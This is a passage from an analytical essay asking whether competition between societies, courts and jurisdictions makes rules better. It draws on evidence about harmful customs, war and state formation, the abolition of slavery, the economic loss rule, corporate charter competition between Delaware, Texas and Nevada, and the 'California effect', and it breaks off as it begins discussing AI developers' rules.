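Both accounts may be partly right, since families would find it easier to join a pledge when their daughters' handwork was worth less. The girls had no say in either account, but the two differ on who benefited. In Mackie's account, the custom trapped nearly everyone and helped nobody, while in Bossen and Gates's, parents gained from their daughters' suffering and the custom ended when that gain disappeared.

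The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many other harmful customs in *Sick Societies* (1992). He objected to colleagues who assumed that a long-lived custom must serve a useful purpose. He called a custom maladaptive if it threatened a society's survival, made so many members unhappy that the society might break up, or damaged people's health so badly that they could not meet their needs.

The Marind-anim of southern New Guinea required a bride to have sex with many of her husband's kinsmen, in the belief that this made women fertile. The ritual probably spread infections that left many women infertile, and the Marind-anim may have seen the falling number of births as a reason to perform it more often. They made up their numbers partly by kidnapping children from neighbouring peoples. Because they were formidable raiders, competition with their neighbours helped to preserve the custom.

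Rising seas cut the people of Tasmania off from Australia, and they had no neighbours for about 10,000 years. They stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and they had little warm clothing in a cold climate. Edgerton thought they could have lived much better. Other researchers reply that giving up fish may have made sense if seals and other game provided more energy. If Edgerton was right, the case fits the claim that competition improves customs, since the Tasmanians had nobody to copy and no rivals to defeat them.

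A sudden disaster can quickly discredit the belief that caused it, though too late for many of the victims. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because a young prophet had promised that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Tens of thousands starved. The prophecy had set a date, so people could see that it had failed. When a ritual lowers fertility over decades, people have no such clear evidence of harm.

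Edgerton chose his examples to show that harmful customs exist, so they aren't evidence of how common such customs are. Glowacki notes that witchcraft beliefs, and beliefs about misfortune that lead to infanticide, recur in many societies. These beliefs can do great harm without solving any particular problem. Other customs work only in some situations. A norm of revenge, for example, may deter attacks but can also start a cycle of killing that threatens the whole society.

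### Studying only the survivors

Anthropologists can live only with groups that still exist, so they can underestimate how harmful a custom is. Suppose half the villages in a region have good soil and harvest 120 sacks of grain, while the rest have poor soil and harvest 90. A village needs 80 sacks to survive. Some villages of both kinds adopt a ritual that wastes a fifth of the harvest. Those with good soil are left with 96 sacks and survive, but those with poor soil are left with 72 and die out.

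The ritual wasted an average of 21 sacks per village and destroyed half the villages that adopted it. A visitor who arrives later finds that the surviving villages with the ritual have 96 sacks on average, while the others have 105. The visitor would therefore put the waste at only 9 sacks per village, and may even conclude that the ritual is a harmless tradition.

The same bias can make a good custom look bad. If sharing grain keeps villages with poor soil alive, a visitor will find more poor villages among those that share than among those that don't.

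Customs can also disappear without being recorded. If Maine fishermen tried a rule in 1910 and dropped it two years later, a historian may never hear of it, whereas the rules that lasted are in the statutes. Many small societies died out because of foreign diseases or colonial armies, so their disappearance is weak evidence about how well their customs had served them.

The New Guinea study avoided part of this bias because it counted the clans that disappeared as well as those that survived. However, it had little information about how the clans' customs differed.

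## The historical record on war, slavery and peace

Historians and archaeologists can study states that no longer exist, so they know more than anthropologists do about rules that lost. Their records also cover thousands of years of war, which many theorists regard as the harshest test of a group's rules. If success in war made rules more peaceful, the winning states should have treated people better than the states they replaced did, including people outside their borders.

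### War and the growth of states

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates how war could have spread the institutions that hold large states together, such as a professional civil service or trust between ethnic groups. These institutions benefit a large society but burden the communities that maintain them. The simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square starts as an independent community, which can gain such institutions but is much more likely to lose them. Communities fight, and the larger and better organised side usually wins. A conquered square may adopt the victor's institutions, and better weapons make this more likely. Military technology spreads outwards from the Eurasian steppe, where people first rode horses to war.

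Turchin and colleagues compared the results with maps of states that covered more than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when such states existed. Without the spread of military technology, it explained only 16%. This is good evidence that empires arose where war was most intense. But the simulation allowed institutions to spread only through war, so it couldn't show whether trade or peaceful imitation mattered more.

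Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested rival explanations in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used the Seshat databank's records on 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was. They then tried 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and religion, in over 100,000 combinations to see which ones in a given century predicted these three measures a century later.

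Only farming and war were consistently useful predictors. The best single predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. According to the equation for size, a society that has acquired both is about twice as large a century later as it would otherwise have been. Explanations based on farming and public works fitted the data much worse than those based on farming and war.

*Rise of the war machines*, an earlier analysis of the same databank, found little sign that cause and effect ran the other way, with large states developing better weapons because they were large. Military technology improved with world population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding, while the size of the individual state made no major difference. Hawaii is a later example of weapons coming before a large state. Several chiefdoms ruled the islands when Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after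 Western arms became available, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to conquer the rest.

None of the three measures shows how well people lived. A kingdom scores higher when it adds another layer of officials, whether they run granaries or collect tribute. War may have favoured rules that made states large and well organised, but such states can still treat their people badly.

### Disputes over the data

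In 2019, members of the Seshat team claimed in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become very large. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) showed that 61% of the data points on such beliefs were missing, and that the team had counted every missing point as an absence of the belief. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known cases, the belief appeared before societies became very large. The team retracted the article, although *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* maintains that the article's main findings hold after the errors are corrected.

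Other critics doubted the data themselves. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, compared Seshat's entries on religion for 12 early Chinese states with entries that specialists had written or checked. Fewer than a third matched. When the article appeared, no named expert had checked the entries for 63% of the societies in the data. Research assistants also collected the data on size and government with less supervision than the data on religion. Turchin, in *They call it coding errors*, pointed out that Slingerland runs a rival database, which is a reason to read the criticism carefully but doesn't answer it.

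Most of the known errors concern religion, and archaeologists can identify swords and city walls more easily than beliefs. Beheim and colleagues found a problem more relevant to war. The 2019 data gave conquered regions the characteristics of their conquerors, so the population of three regions appeared to jump from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. This especially affects tests of whether war makes societies larger, because every conquest by a distant empire then looks like local growth.

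Few researchers have checked the result with other data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this kind of research, found eight quantitative works on the growth of complex societies, six of which relied on Seshat.

### Order at home and violence abroad

War can favour peace within a state because feuds keep fighters at home. Suppose a valley has ten villages with 100 fighters each. If the villages feud, each keeps 60 fighters back as guards, and together they can send 400 against an invader. If a ruler stops the feuds and each village needs only 10 guards, they can send 900. Selection through war therefore favours peace within the valley, but it favours mercy towards the next valley only if mercy helps to win.

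Researchers disagree about whether this made people safer. *Origins of warfare and violence* argues that a person was probably more likely to die in war in a society without central rulers than in a more complex one. Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* describes a study in which two anthropologists concluded that states are no less violent, but that people in large populations have better odds of surviving a war. For example, a raid that kills 5 people in a village of 100 kills one in 20, while a war that kills 5,000 people in a state of a million kills one in 200. People in large states may therefore be safer because there are more of them, even if their rules are no gentler.

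Whether a state attacks its neighbours also depends on who decides and who bears the losses. *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies* (Hunt, Patel and colleagues, 2024) models groups that meet over a contested resource. If only one group is aggressive, it takes everything. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the loser suffers more than the resource is worth. At equilibrium, the chance that a group is aggressive equals a decision-maker's share of the gain divided by his share of the loss.

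For example, take groups with 10 leaders and 90 followers, where the resource is worth 100 and the group that loses a fight suffers a loss of 200. If everyone shares equally, each person stands to gain 1 or lose 2, so groups are aggressive half the time. Now suppose each leader takes twice as much of the gain as a follower but bears the same loss. A leader then stands to gain about 1.8 and a follower about 0.9. If leaders decide, groups are aggressive 91% of the time, and 83% of meetings end in a fight. If followers decide, these figures fall to 45% and 21%.

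The model is about animals in general and leaves out most of what makes human politics complicated. It also predicts that sharing decisions makes groups more aggressive, not less, when leaders risk more than their followers do. But it fits the idea that rules benefit whoever can enforce them. A king who keeps the plunder and stays behind the lines has reason to go on fighting after his subjects would have stopped.

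### Killing enemies who cannot fight

Large states mostly won their wars against smaller societies, so if war had selected for mercy or for cruelty, the two kinds of society should treat enemies differently. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, looked for such a difference in 73 societies. Most of the evidence came from anthropologists' reports and the rest from historical and archaeological work. The sample excludes wars between nation-states from the First World War onwards.

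Basava divided enemies into eight categories by sex and age group (infants, children, younger adults and older adults), and counted how many of these each society tended to kill. A society that killed only young men scored 1, and one that killed everybody scored 8. The measure of complexity combined population, levels of government and centralisation.

| | Estimated effect on the score | 95% interval |
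|---|---|---|
| Social complexity, per unit | −0.13 | −0.83 to 0.58 |
| Formal military organisation | −0.59 | −1.73 to 0.54 |
| Violent political expansion | +1.04 | −0.21 to 2.20 |

Complexity made almost no difference. Societies that expanded by conquest may have killed more widely, but the interval includes zero. On at least some occasions, people in 33 of the 73 societies killed enemies regardless of age or sex, and people in 13 killed only male warriors.

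The intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect. The sample is also not random, because Basava could include only societies whose conduct in war somebody had described. Some entries cover long periods in which customs probably changed. The study is better evidence against a strong trend towards mercy than against a weak one.

Societies of every size had rules of restraint in war. The Kapauku of New Guinea forbade warriors to injure women and girls, even women who were attacking them, but allowed them to kill very small boys. Islamic scholars generally told armies to spare women, children and the old, unless they took up arms. Small states that often fought one another, such as those in early Greece and precolonial West Africa, shared rules of conduct.

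Basava also describes codes that gave outsiders no protection. Under the ancient Egyptian idea of *ma'at*, or divine order, foreigners were rebels against the pharaoh, so the state could present invasion and slaughter as law enforcement. Europeans later developed rules to protect civilians but generally did not apply them to the people they colonised.

### Why peace needs enforcement

Peace often benefits both sides, because neighbours can trade, marry and share water in a drought. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026) reviews many such arrangements, along with a comparison of traditional societies in which communities that traded more food fought less. But these benefits don't reliably keep the peace. Some societies often fight the groups they marry into, and other research has found that disputes between trading partners turn into war more often than disputes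 between societies that trade little. Among the Turkana, negotiated truces that let both sides share pasture are usually short.

Glowacki explains in *The evolution of peace* (2024) that a group can gain from peace while some of its members gain from raiding, and that those members can end the peace for everyone. Groups therefore need ways to restrain their own raiders and to settle disputes so that one killing does not lead to many.

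Suppose two groups have 100 men each, and every man gains 10 units a year from peace. Five young men in one group can each steal cattle worth 20 units, but the raid will end the peace for a year. Each raider gains 10 units overall. The other 95 men in their group lose a total of 950 units, and the neighbours lose 1,000 as well as their cattle. A fine of more than 10 units per raider would prevent the raid if someone could collect it. If the raid still happens, the raiders' group could return the cattle and pay their value again as compensation. This would take 200 units, far less than the 1,000 its members would lose in a year without peace. But the neighbours have to believe that they will be paid, and someone has to stop their own angry young men from taking revenge first.

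This explains why a peace that would benefit nearly everyone can be hard to reach. Glowacki adds that the abilities that make peace possible also make larger wars possible. Elders who can stop 500 men from raiding may also be able to send them all to war. Selection could therefore favour strong institutions whether or not they keep the peace.

### Guns and village courts among the Enga

The Enga had many of the institutions that Glowacki describes. Basava, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Polly Wiessner, recounts that their rules of war protected women, children, the wounded, refugees and members of uninvolved clans. Clans paid reparations and exchanged wealth, so men could win status by making peace as well as by fighting. Both sides had a reason to stop short of destroying each other because they would have to deal with each other again.

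In *Toward Peace* (2012), Wiessner and Nitze Pupu, an Enga lawyer, describe what happened when these rules broke down around 1990, after young men acquired modern guns. Clans hired gunmen, and thousands of people died over the next two decades. Eventually most people wanted the wars to end. Village courts, in which local magistrates applied customary law with some state backing, began to bring clans together early and arrange compensation. By about 2010, they were stopping many wars after only a few deaths.

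Here, people improved their rules because war had become unbearable, as a supporter of selection might hope. But competition had first rewarded the clans that armed themselves, and leaders made the improvements by deliberately adapting old institutions. This took about 20 years and did not remove the guns.

The improvement was also fragile. In February 2024, clans and hired gunmen used military rifles in a fight near Wapenamanda in Enga Province that killed dozens of men. That September, fighting around the province's Porgera gold mine killed at least 20 more people. These deaths show that the courts could not reliably contain large, well-armed alliances. The courts may still have achieved something, because most disputes that a court settles never make the news.

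### Whether discontent ended slavery

Slavery is the hardest test for the idea that rules fall when they make people miserable, and for Cohen's argument that slavery's injustice contributed to its end. Enslaved people had reason to resist wherever slavery existed, yet it lasted for most of recorded history. Babylonian law regulated it almost 4,000 years ago, and Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. Slavery also survived revolts that lasted for years. Spartacus's followers fought Rome for about two years in the first century BCE before they were defeated, and rebels in southern Iraq, many of them enslaved Africans, held out for 14 years in the ninth century CE before their revolt failed too.

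Enslaved people had been discontented for thousands of years, so their discontent alone cannot explain why slavery disappeared from the Americas within about a century. Something else must have changed, such as their power to resist, their owners' profits, or the opinions and interests of everyone else.

Resistance mattered most in Saint-Domingue, a French colony in the Caribbean where nearly nine in ten people were enslaved. They rose in 1791, during the French Revolution. By 1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain, and its officials in the colony needed soldiers, so they offered freedom to slaves who would fight. The government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year. Napoleon later sent an army to regain control, but the former slaves defeated it after it was weakened by yellow fever, and they founded Haiti in 1804.

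After a revolt ended slavery in Saint-Domingue, competition helped slavery elsewhere. Saint-Domingue had been the world's leading sugar producer, so the revolt made slavery more profitable for planters in Cuba and Brazil, who bought more slaves to take over its markets.

Historians have argued for decades about whether slavery was failing as a business before abolition. Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once the West Indian plantations had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still valuable and expanding when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In the United States, slave prices rose steeply in the 1850s, which suggests that buyers expected slavery to last.

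Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that American slavery was profitable for owners and that large plantations produced more from the same resources than free farms did. Most economic historians accept that slavery was profitable. The productivity claim is more controversial, partly because owners forced people to work harder than free workers would have chosen to, and partly because the calculation relied on an unusually good year for cotton. Selection by profit would have kept slavery, because owners' profits did not include the harm to the people they enslaved.

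Moral campaigning seems to have been important in ending the British slave trade. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against it in 1792, and many gave up slave-grown sugar. Most of them had nothing to gain financially. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years, which is hard to explain if Britain was acting in its economic interest.

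But the campaign needed help from revolt and politics. When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, it left slavery itself in place. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the authorities executed hundreds of them. The rebellion and its suppression persuaded more people in Britain that slavery could not continue safely. In 1832, a reform of Parliament weakened the planters' influence, and the next year Parliament passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. To buy off the owners, who could have blocked the change, Britain paid them 20 million pounds in compensation. The enslaved received nothing, and most of them had to keep working for their former owners for several more years.

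In the United States, slavery ended through a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The northern states did not at first fight to abolish it. Enslaved people fled to the Union army in large numbers, which deprived the South of workers and forced the Union government to decide what to do with them. About 180,000 Black men, many of them formerly enslaved, then served in that army. The South's defeat ended a profitable rule that its supporters had been ready to defend indefinitely. The North won largely because it had more people and factories, so a richer or better-armed South might have kept slavery.

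Brazil comes closest to fitting the theory of discontent. In 1887 and 1888, enslaved people left the coffee plantations of São Paulo in such numbers that many planters gave up and freed the rest. Army officers had asked the government not to use soldiers to hunt runaways. Once nobody would enforce the rule, Parliament abolished slavery in 1888. By then Brazil was the last country in the Americas to allow it, and an abolitionist movement in the cities was helping people escape.

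Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. Some credit enslaved Americans with freeing themselves, while others think their flight would have achieved little without Lincoln's government and its army. They also disagree about how far the Jamaican rebellion hastened a British abolition law that campaigners were already demanding. Christopher Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that Britain's loss of its American colonies made opposition to slavery attractive as a way to restore the country's moral reputation. If he is right, the largest campaign against slavery owed much to the outcome of a war fought over other issues.

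## Evidence from courts and competing jurisdictions

Unlike most customs, court decisions leave a dated record of which rule the judges applied and why. Rubin and Priest expected lawsuits to push the law towards efficient rules. A researcher can test this by collecting the appeals on one legal question and checking which rule the judges chose each time.

### The economic loss rule

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) examines how the economic loss rule developed. Suppose a builder fits windows carelessly and the rain comes in. If the water ruins the owner's sofa, she can sue the builder in tort. If her only loss is the price of refitting the windows, the rule bars a tort claim and leaves her with whatever her contract provides. Defenders of the rule argue that it is efficient because owners and builders can agree beforehand who pays for bad work, and they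 know their business better than a judge does.

Niblett and colleagues read 461 state appeal court decisions on construction from 1970 to 2005 and recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception. Most states accept exceptions for fraud and for damage to other property. Niblett and colleagues called an exception "idiosyncratic" if only a few courts accepted it and others had rejected it in similar cases. For example, Colorado's courts hold that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, while Utah's don't. If the law was converging on an efficient rule, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer, and on a stricter view of efficiency, so should all exceptions.

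For about 25 years, the law seemed to be converging. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to around 10% of cases by the mid-1990s, but then became more common again, as did exceptions in general. Niblett and colleagues remark that they would have reported convergence if they had written ten years earlier. Their search missed many early cases in which the court never mentioned the rule, and owners probably won more of those. The early decline in exceptions may therefore have been steeper than it looks, but the missing cases don't explain the later rise.

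The rate of exceptions also differed between states, from 16% of cases in New York to 53% in California. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California but more common in Florida. Building work is much the same everywhere, and economic growth, judges' politics and the way states choose judges did not explain the differences.

Owners and their lawyers adapted to the rule by alleging fraud or misrepresentation instead of negligence, which explains some of the rise in the widely accepted exceptions. It doesn't explain the idiosyncratic ones, because courts were adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. This is hard to reconcile with Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, in which judges improve the law by considering more facts. Judges' sympathy for weak plaintiffs may have played a part. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 18% of cases where a weak plaintiff, such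 as a homeowner, faced a strong defendant, but in only 7% of cases where both sides were strong. However, they were just as likely to make them for strong plaintiffs against weak defendants, in a sample of only 34 cases.

The result counts against the theory that lawsuits make the law efficient, and it is more convincing because one of the three researchers, Richard Posner, had long argued that the common law was largely efficient. But it doesn't refute every version of the theory. About 88% of the decisions followed the rule with its widely accepted exceptions, and Cooter and Kornhauser's model predicts a lasting mixture of efficient and inefficient rules. The study also covers only one rule in one industry.

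Departing from the rule can sometimes be good for people. In a 1965 New Jersey case, a man had bought a defective carpet from a dealer who then went out of business, so the dealer's warranty was worthless. The court let him recover his loss from the manufacturer, whereas under the strict rule he would have recovered nothing.

### Common-law and civil-law countries

Economists have also compared whole legal systems. England and most of its former colonies have common law, while France, much of continental Europe and their former colonies have civil law, which relies less on precedent and more on codes that legislators write. *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2008) summarises a decade of research which found that common-law countries protect investors better, regulate less and have more independent courts. One explanation is that judges can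 adapt the law to new circumstances more easily than legislators can.

Colonial powers imposed legal traditions on most countries. This makes the comparison attractive to researchers, since the results can't be due to rich countries choosing common law. But colonial powers also brought languages, schools, settlers and trading partners, any of which could have affected the economy. And if common law spread by conquest, we can learn little from its spread about whether it was better for the people who received it.

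The link to prosperity is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson separated rules that help people enforce contracts from rules that protect people against seizure by the government or other powerful people. Legal tradition mostly affects contract rules, and these seemed to matter only for the form that finance takes. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that people can often get around weak courts by writing their contracts differently, but find it harder to protect themselves from a government that takes their property.

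Other researchers questioned the data and the timing. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, Holger Spamann (2010) rechecked the scores for shareholder protection with help from local lawyers, and the advantage of common-law countries disappeared. In *The Great Reversals*, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2003) showed that the French stock market in 1913 was about twice as large as the American one, relative to the size of each economy. France had civil law then too, so its legal tradition alone cannot explain why its market later fell behind.

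Even a reliable advantage for common law would not show that lawsuits had produced it. Much investor protection in common-law countries comes from legislation, such as the American securities laws of the 1930s. Legal origins theory also treats each tradition as largely fixed since colonial times, whereas Rubin and Priest tried to explain how individual rules change.

### The race for company charters

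Governments have a reason to change the law that judges don't, because they can lose firms to rivals. An American company may incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. That state's law governs the relations between its managers, directors and shareholders, and the company pays the state for its charter. New Jersey was once the leading home for large companies, but in 1913 it tightened its law and many of them left for Delaware. New Jersey soon undid most of the changes, but the companies stayed in Delaware.

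William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that states competing for incorporations were in a race to the bottom. Managers largely decide where a company incorporates, so states that want the revenue offer laws that please managers and protect shareholders less. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that managers cannot ignore investors. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares. The company then finds it harder to raise money and may fail, or someone may buy it cheaply and replace its managers. Winter therefore expected states to compete to offer laws that investors like.

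Winter's argument is strongest when a company first sells shares, and Cary's is strongest afterwards. Suppose a company is worth 100 million dollars under a strict law. Under a lax law, its manager could take 5 million for himself and waste another 3 million, so the shares would be worth 92 million. A founder who sells all her shares but stays on as manager would end up with 97 million under the lax law and 100 million under the strict one, so she chooses the strict one. Years later, a manager who owns 2% of the shares would gain 5 million by moving the company to the lax state and lose only 160,000 dollars on his shares. He would want to move, though he would need to win the shareholders' vote.

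Researchers have tried to measure which effect is larger. In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano found that shares tended to gain value around the time companies changed their state of incorporation, usually to Delaware. This supports Winter's argument, but companies often change states when they are planning something else, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may have been reacting to those plans.

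In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines compared companies incorporated in Delaware with similar ones incorporated elsewhere. Between 1981 and 1996, the Delaware companies were worth about 5% more. In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian found that only small firms had this advantage and that it disappeared after 1996. Larger firms, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002.

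In *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (2003), Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen studied what attracts companies to a state. Many states had passed laws that make hostile takeovers harder, which protects managers from being replaced. Bebchuk and Cohen estimated that a state with all the standard laws of this kind kept 49% of its local companies, compared with 23% for a state with none. This fits Cary's view if such laws harm shareholders.

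These studies suggest that competition did shareholders neither serious harm nor much good. They measure only share values, so if a law that blocks takeovers saved the jobs of workers whose factory a new owner would have closed, the estimates would not count that as a benefit.

### Delaware against Texas and Nevada

Delaware had few serious rivals for decades, so researchers could seldom watch the race as it happened. That changed in January 2024, when its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, struck down a pay package of 56 billion dollars that Tesla had granted to Elon Musk. Tesla moved to Texas, and other companies complained that the court had become unpredictable. (Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.)

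Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. Suppose a shareholder who controls a company wants to sell it a building he owns. He has a reason to overcharge. Under earlier court decisions, the sale could escape close scrutiny only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that either approval is now enough, except in deals that take a company private. The law also limits shareholders' access to company records, which they use to prepare lawsuits.

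The statute's supporters stressed the need to keep Delaware's lead and protect its revenue from companies, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state. Cary had described the same motive. This revenue was about 2.05 billion dollars in the 2025 fiscal year, or roughly 2,000 dollars for each resident of the state, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged the statute in a suit over the company's 117-million-dollar purchase from its controlling shareholder. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute, including its application to most deals made before it passed.

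Texas went further in one respect. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes a 2025 law that lets a company bar shareholders who own less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%, from suing on its behalf. At a company worth $20 billion, 3% is $600 million of stock. A man with 100 shares in Southwest Airlines sued its directors for ending free checked bags, and a federal court dismissed the case because he owned too little stock. Many shareholders may be glad of that, since lawsuits over ordinary business decisions use up their company's money. But the same threshold would also stop a small shareholder from suing directors who had cheated the company. Nevada passed a law in 2025 that set out the duties of controlling shareholders and protected directors' business decisions.

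Few public companies have moved so far. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that Delaware lost 11 more large public companies than it gained between January 2024 and June 2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years. The Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising 'DExit' Trend* (2026) counted ten moves to Texas in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and seven from Delaware to Nevada. A&O Shearman, which counted proposals rather than completed moves, found 26 to Texas in 2025 and more than that by mid-April 2026.

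Most other companies seem unworried. Founders set up 28% more corporations in Delaware in 2025 than in 2024. The legal scholar Andrew Verstein points out in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (2026) that private companies bring in about two thirds of the state's revenue from charters, so the departure of a few famous public ones matters less than people might think from the headlines. However, among companies about to sell shares to the public, the proportion incorporated in Delaware fell from about 93% in 2020 to nearly 70% in 2025, by the state's own figures. If investors distrusted the rival laws, Winter would expect founders to pay for it when they sell these shares. The mix of companies that go public varies from year to year, so part of the fall may be unrelated to the law.

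The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that most public companies proposing to leave have been led by their founder or had a controlling shareholder. In 2026, Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake held enough votes to move Dell Technologies to Texas whatever the other shareholders wanted. At Texas Capital, a Dallas bank, a similar proposal failed in April after two firms that advise investors on how to vote opposed it. Kline (2026), in *Why one bank is determined to reincorporate in Texas*, reports that the bank's chief executive will try again. ExxonMobil's shareholders agreed in May to move the company from New Jersey to Texas, and Goodwin (2026), in *Read the fine print*, observes that it had opted out of the Texas provisions that critics attack. Shareholders therefore seem to get better terms where managers need their votes.

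It is too early to know whether the new laws have made shareholders worse off, but an older study gives some reason for concern. In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. Nevada's lax law may have encouraged carelessness, or it may have attracted companies that were already careless. If it attracted them, competition between states doesn't make every company worse, but it lets the worst ones choose laxer rules.

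### How strict product rules spread

Competition between jurisdictions can also make rules stricter. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), and contrasted it with the race that Cary saw in Delaware. Los Angeles had severe smog, and Congress allowed California to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Car makers met the limits because they wanted to sell cars there. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, and more than a dozen eventually did. National standards later moved closer to California's.

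Suppose a firm sells 100,000 cars a year in a market with strict emissions rules and 300,000 elsewhere, and makes a profit of 1,000 dollars on each. A cleaner engine adds 150 dollars to the cost of a car, and buyers will not pay extra for it. Making two versions of the car instead of one costs an extra 50 million dollars a year.

| What the firm does | Annual loss of profit |
|---|---|
| Leaves the strict market | 100 million dollars |
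| Makes a clean version for the strict market only | 65 million dollars |
| Makes every car clean | 60 million dollars |

The firm makes every car clean, so people breathe better air even in places that never passed the rule. This result depends on the size of the strict market and the price of the engine. If the strict market bought only 30,000 cars, the firm would lose 30 million dollars by leaving it and about 50 million by making every car clean, so it would leave. If the engine cost 200 dollars a car, the firm in the table would do best to make two versions and sell the cleaner one only in the strict market.

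A firm that has already paid for cleaner engines may want everyone else to pay as well. Vogel describes how German car makers, who sold many cars in the United States and already had the technology, supported stricter exhaust limits in Europe in the 1980s. French and Italian firms, who sold mostly small cars at home, resisted them. The limits would be harder on these rivals, so the German firms' commercial interest happened to favour cleaner air.

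But the same process would spread a strict rule that did no good. Exporters adapt to a large market's rules because they want to sell there, whether or not the rules protect anyone, and some standards mainly protect local producers from foreign competition. Whether a rule is good depends on the politics of the place that made it. A higher government can also stop the process. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that revoked California's permission for several of its newer vehicle rules, including one that would have phased out sales of new petrol cars. California and other states sued to challenge the resolutions.

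Factories are a harder case than cars, because a government can inspect an imported steel beam at the border but can't tell from it how much the steelworks pollutes the air its neighbours breathe. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), Michael Greenstone studied American counties that had to regulate their factories more strictly because they broke federal air-quality limits. He estimated that these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties. Some of the work probably moved to the other counties instead of disappearing.

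People in the stricter counties also gained. Kenneth Chay and Greenstone (2003), in *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, estimated that the law prevented about 1,300 infant deaths in 1972. A county that set strict limits on its own while competing for factories would have lost jobs long before anyone could count the infants who survived. National limits kept counties from allowing ever dirtier air to attract factories.

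### Which way the race goes

Whether competition strengthens or weakens a rule depends first on who can move and what they lose by moving. A company can change its state of incorporation with a vote and some paperwork, while its offices, customers and investors stay where they are. A steelmaker that moves its production has to build a new steelworks. A car maker can build its cars anywhere, but it still has to meet California's rules to sell them there.

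It also matters whether the people harmed by a decision can make it expensive for those who make it. New investors can pay less for shares if they expect the managers to cheat them. A factory's neighbours have no similar payment to reduce. They can complain or vote, but if the factory threatens to leave, some will worry more about losing their jobs than about the smoke.

| | Company law | Factory pollution | Car exhaust |
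|---|---|---|---|
| Who can move? | the company, cheaply | the factory, at some expense | the factory, but not its customers |
| Who bears the harm? | mainly shareholders | mainly neighbours | people where the cars are driven |
| Must firms follow the rule to reach buyers or investors? | no | usually not | yes |
| Likely result of competition | mixed | weaker rules, unless a national limit applies | stricter rules, if the market is large |

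Governments can sometimes change the answer to the third question. A company that moves from Delaware to Nevada must still follow federal rules on what it tells investors, because these apply to any company that sells shares to the American public. To escape them, it would have to give up American investors, a much larger sacrifice than leaving Delaware's courts.

The European Union has begun to do something similar for pollution from factories. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium have owed a charge based on the carbon that foreign producers emitted in making them. A steelworks that moves abroad can therefore no longer avoid all of Europe's carbon price on steel it sells back to Europe, though it still avoids all of it on steel it sells elsewhere.

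## How AI rules have fared under competition so far

AI developers are harder to regulate than steelmakers, since they can train a model in one country and sell it over the internet in most others. They also compete for customers, engineers and investors. Some of the rules they work under are laws, and others are their own policies, which they can rewrite whenever they like.

In this section, protection means the precautions these rules require for people AI could harm. It is only a stand-in for welfare, because most of the rules are too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent.

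### Anthropic's promise to pause

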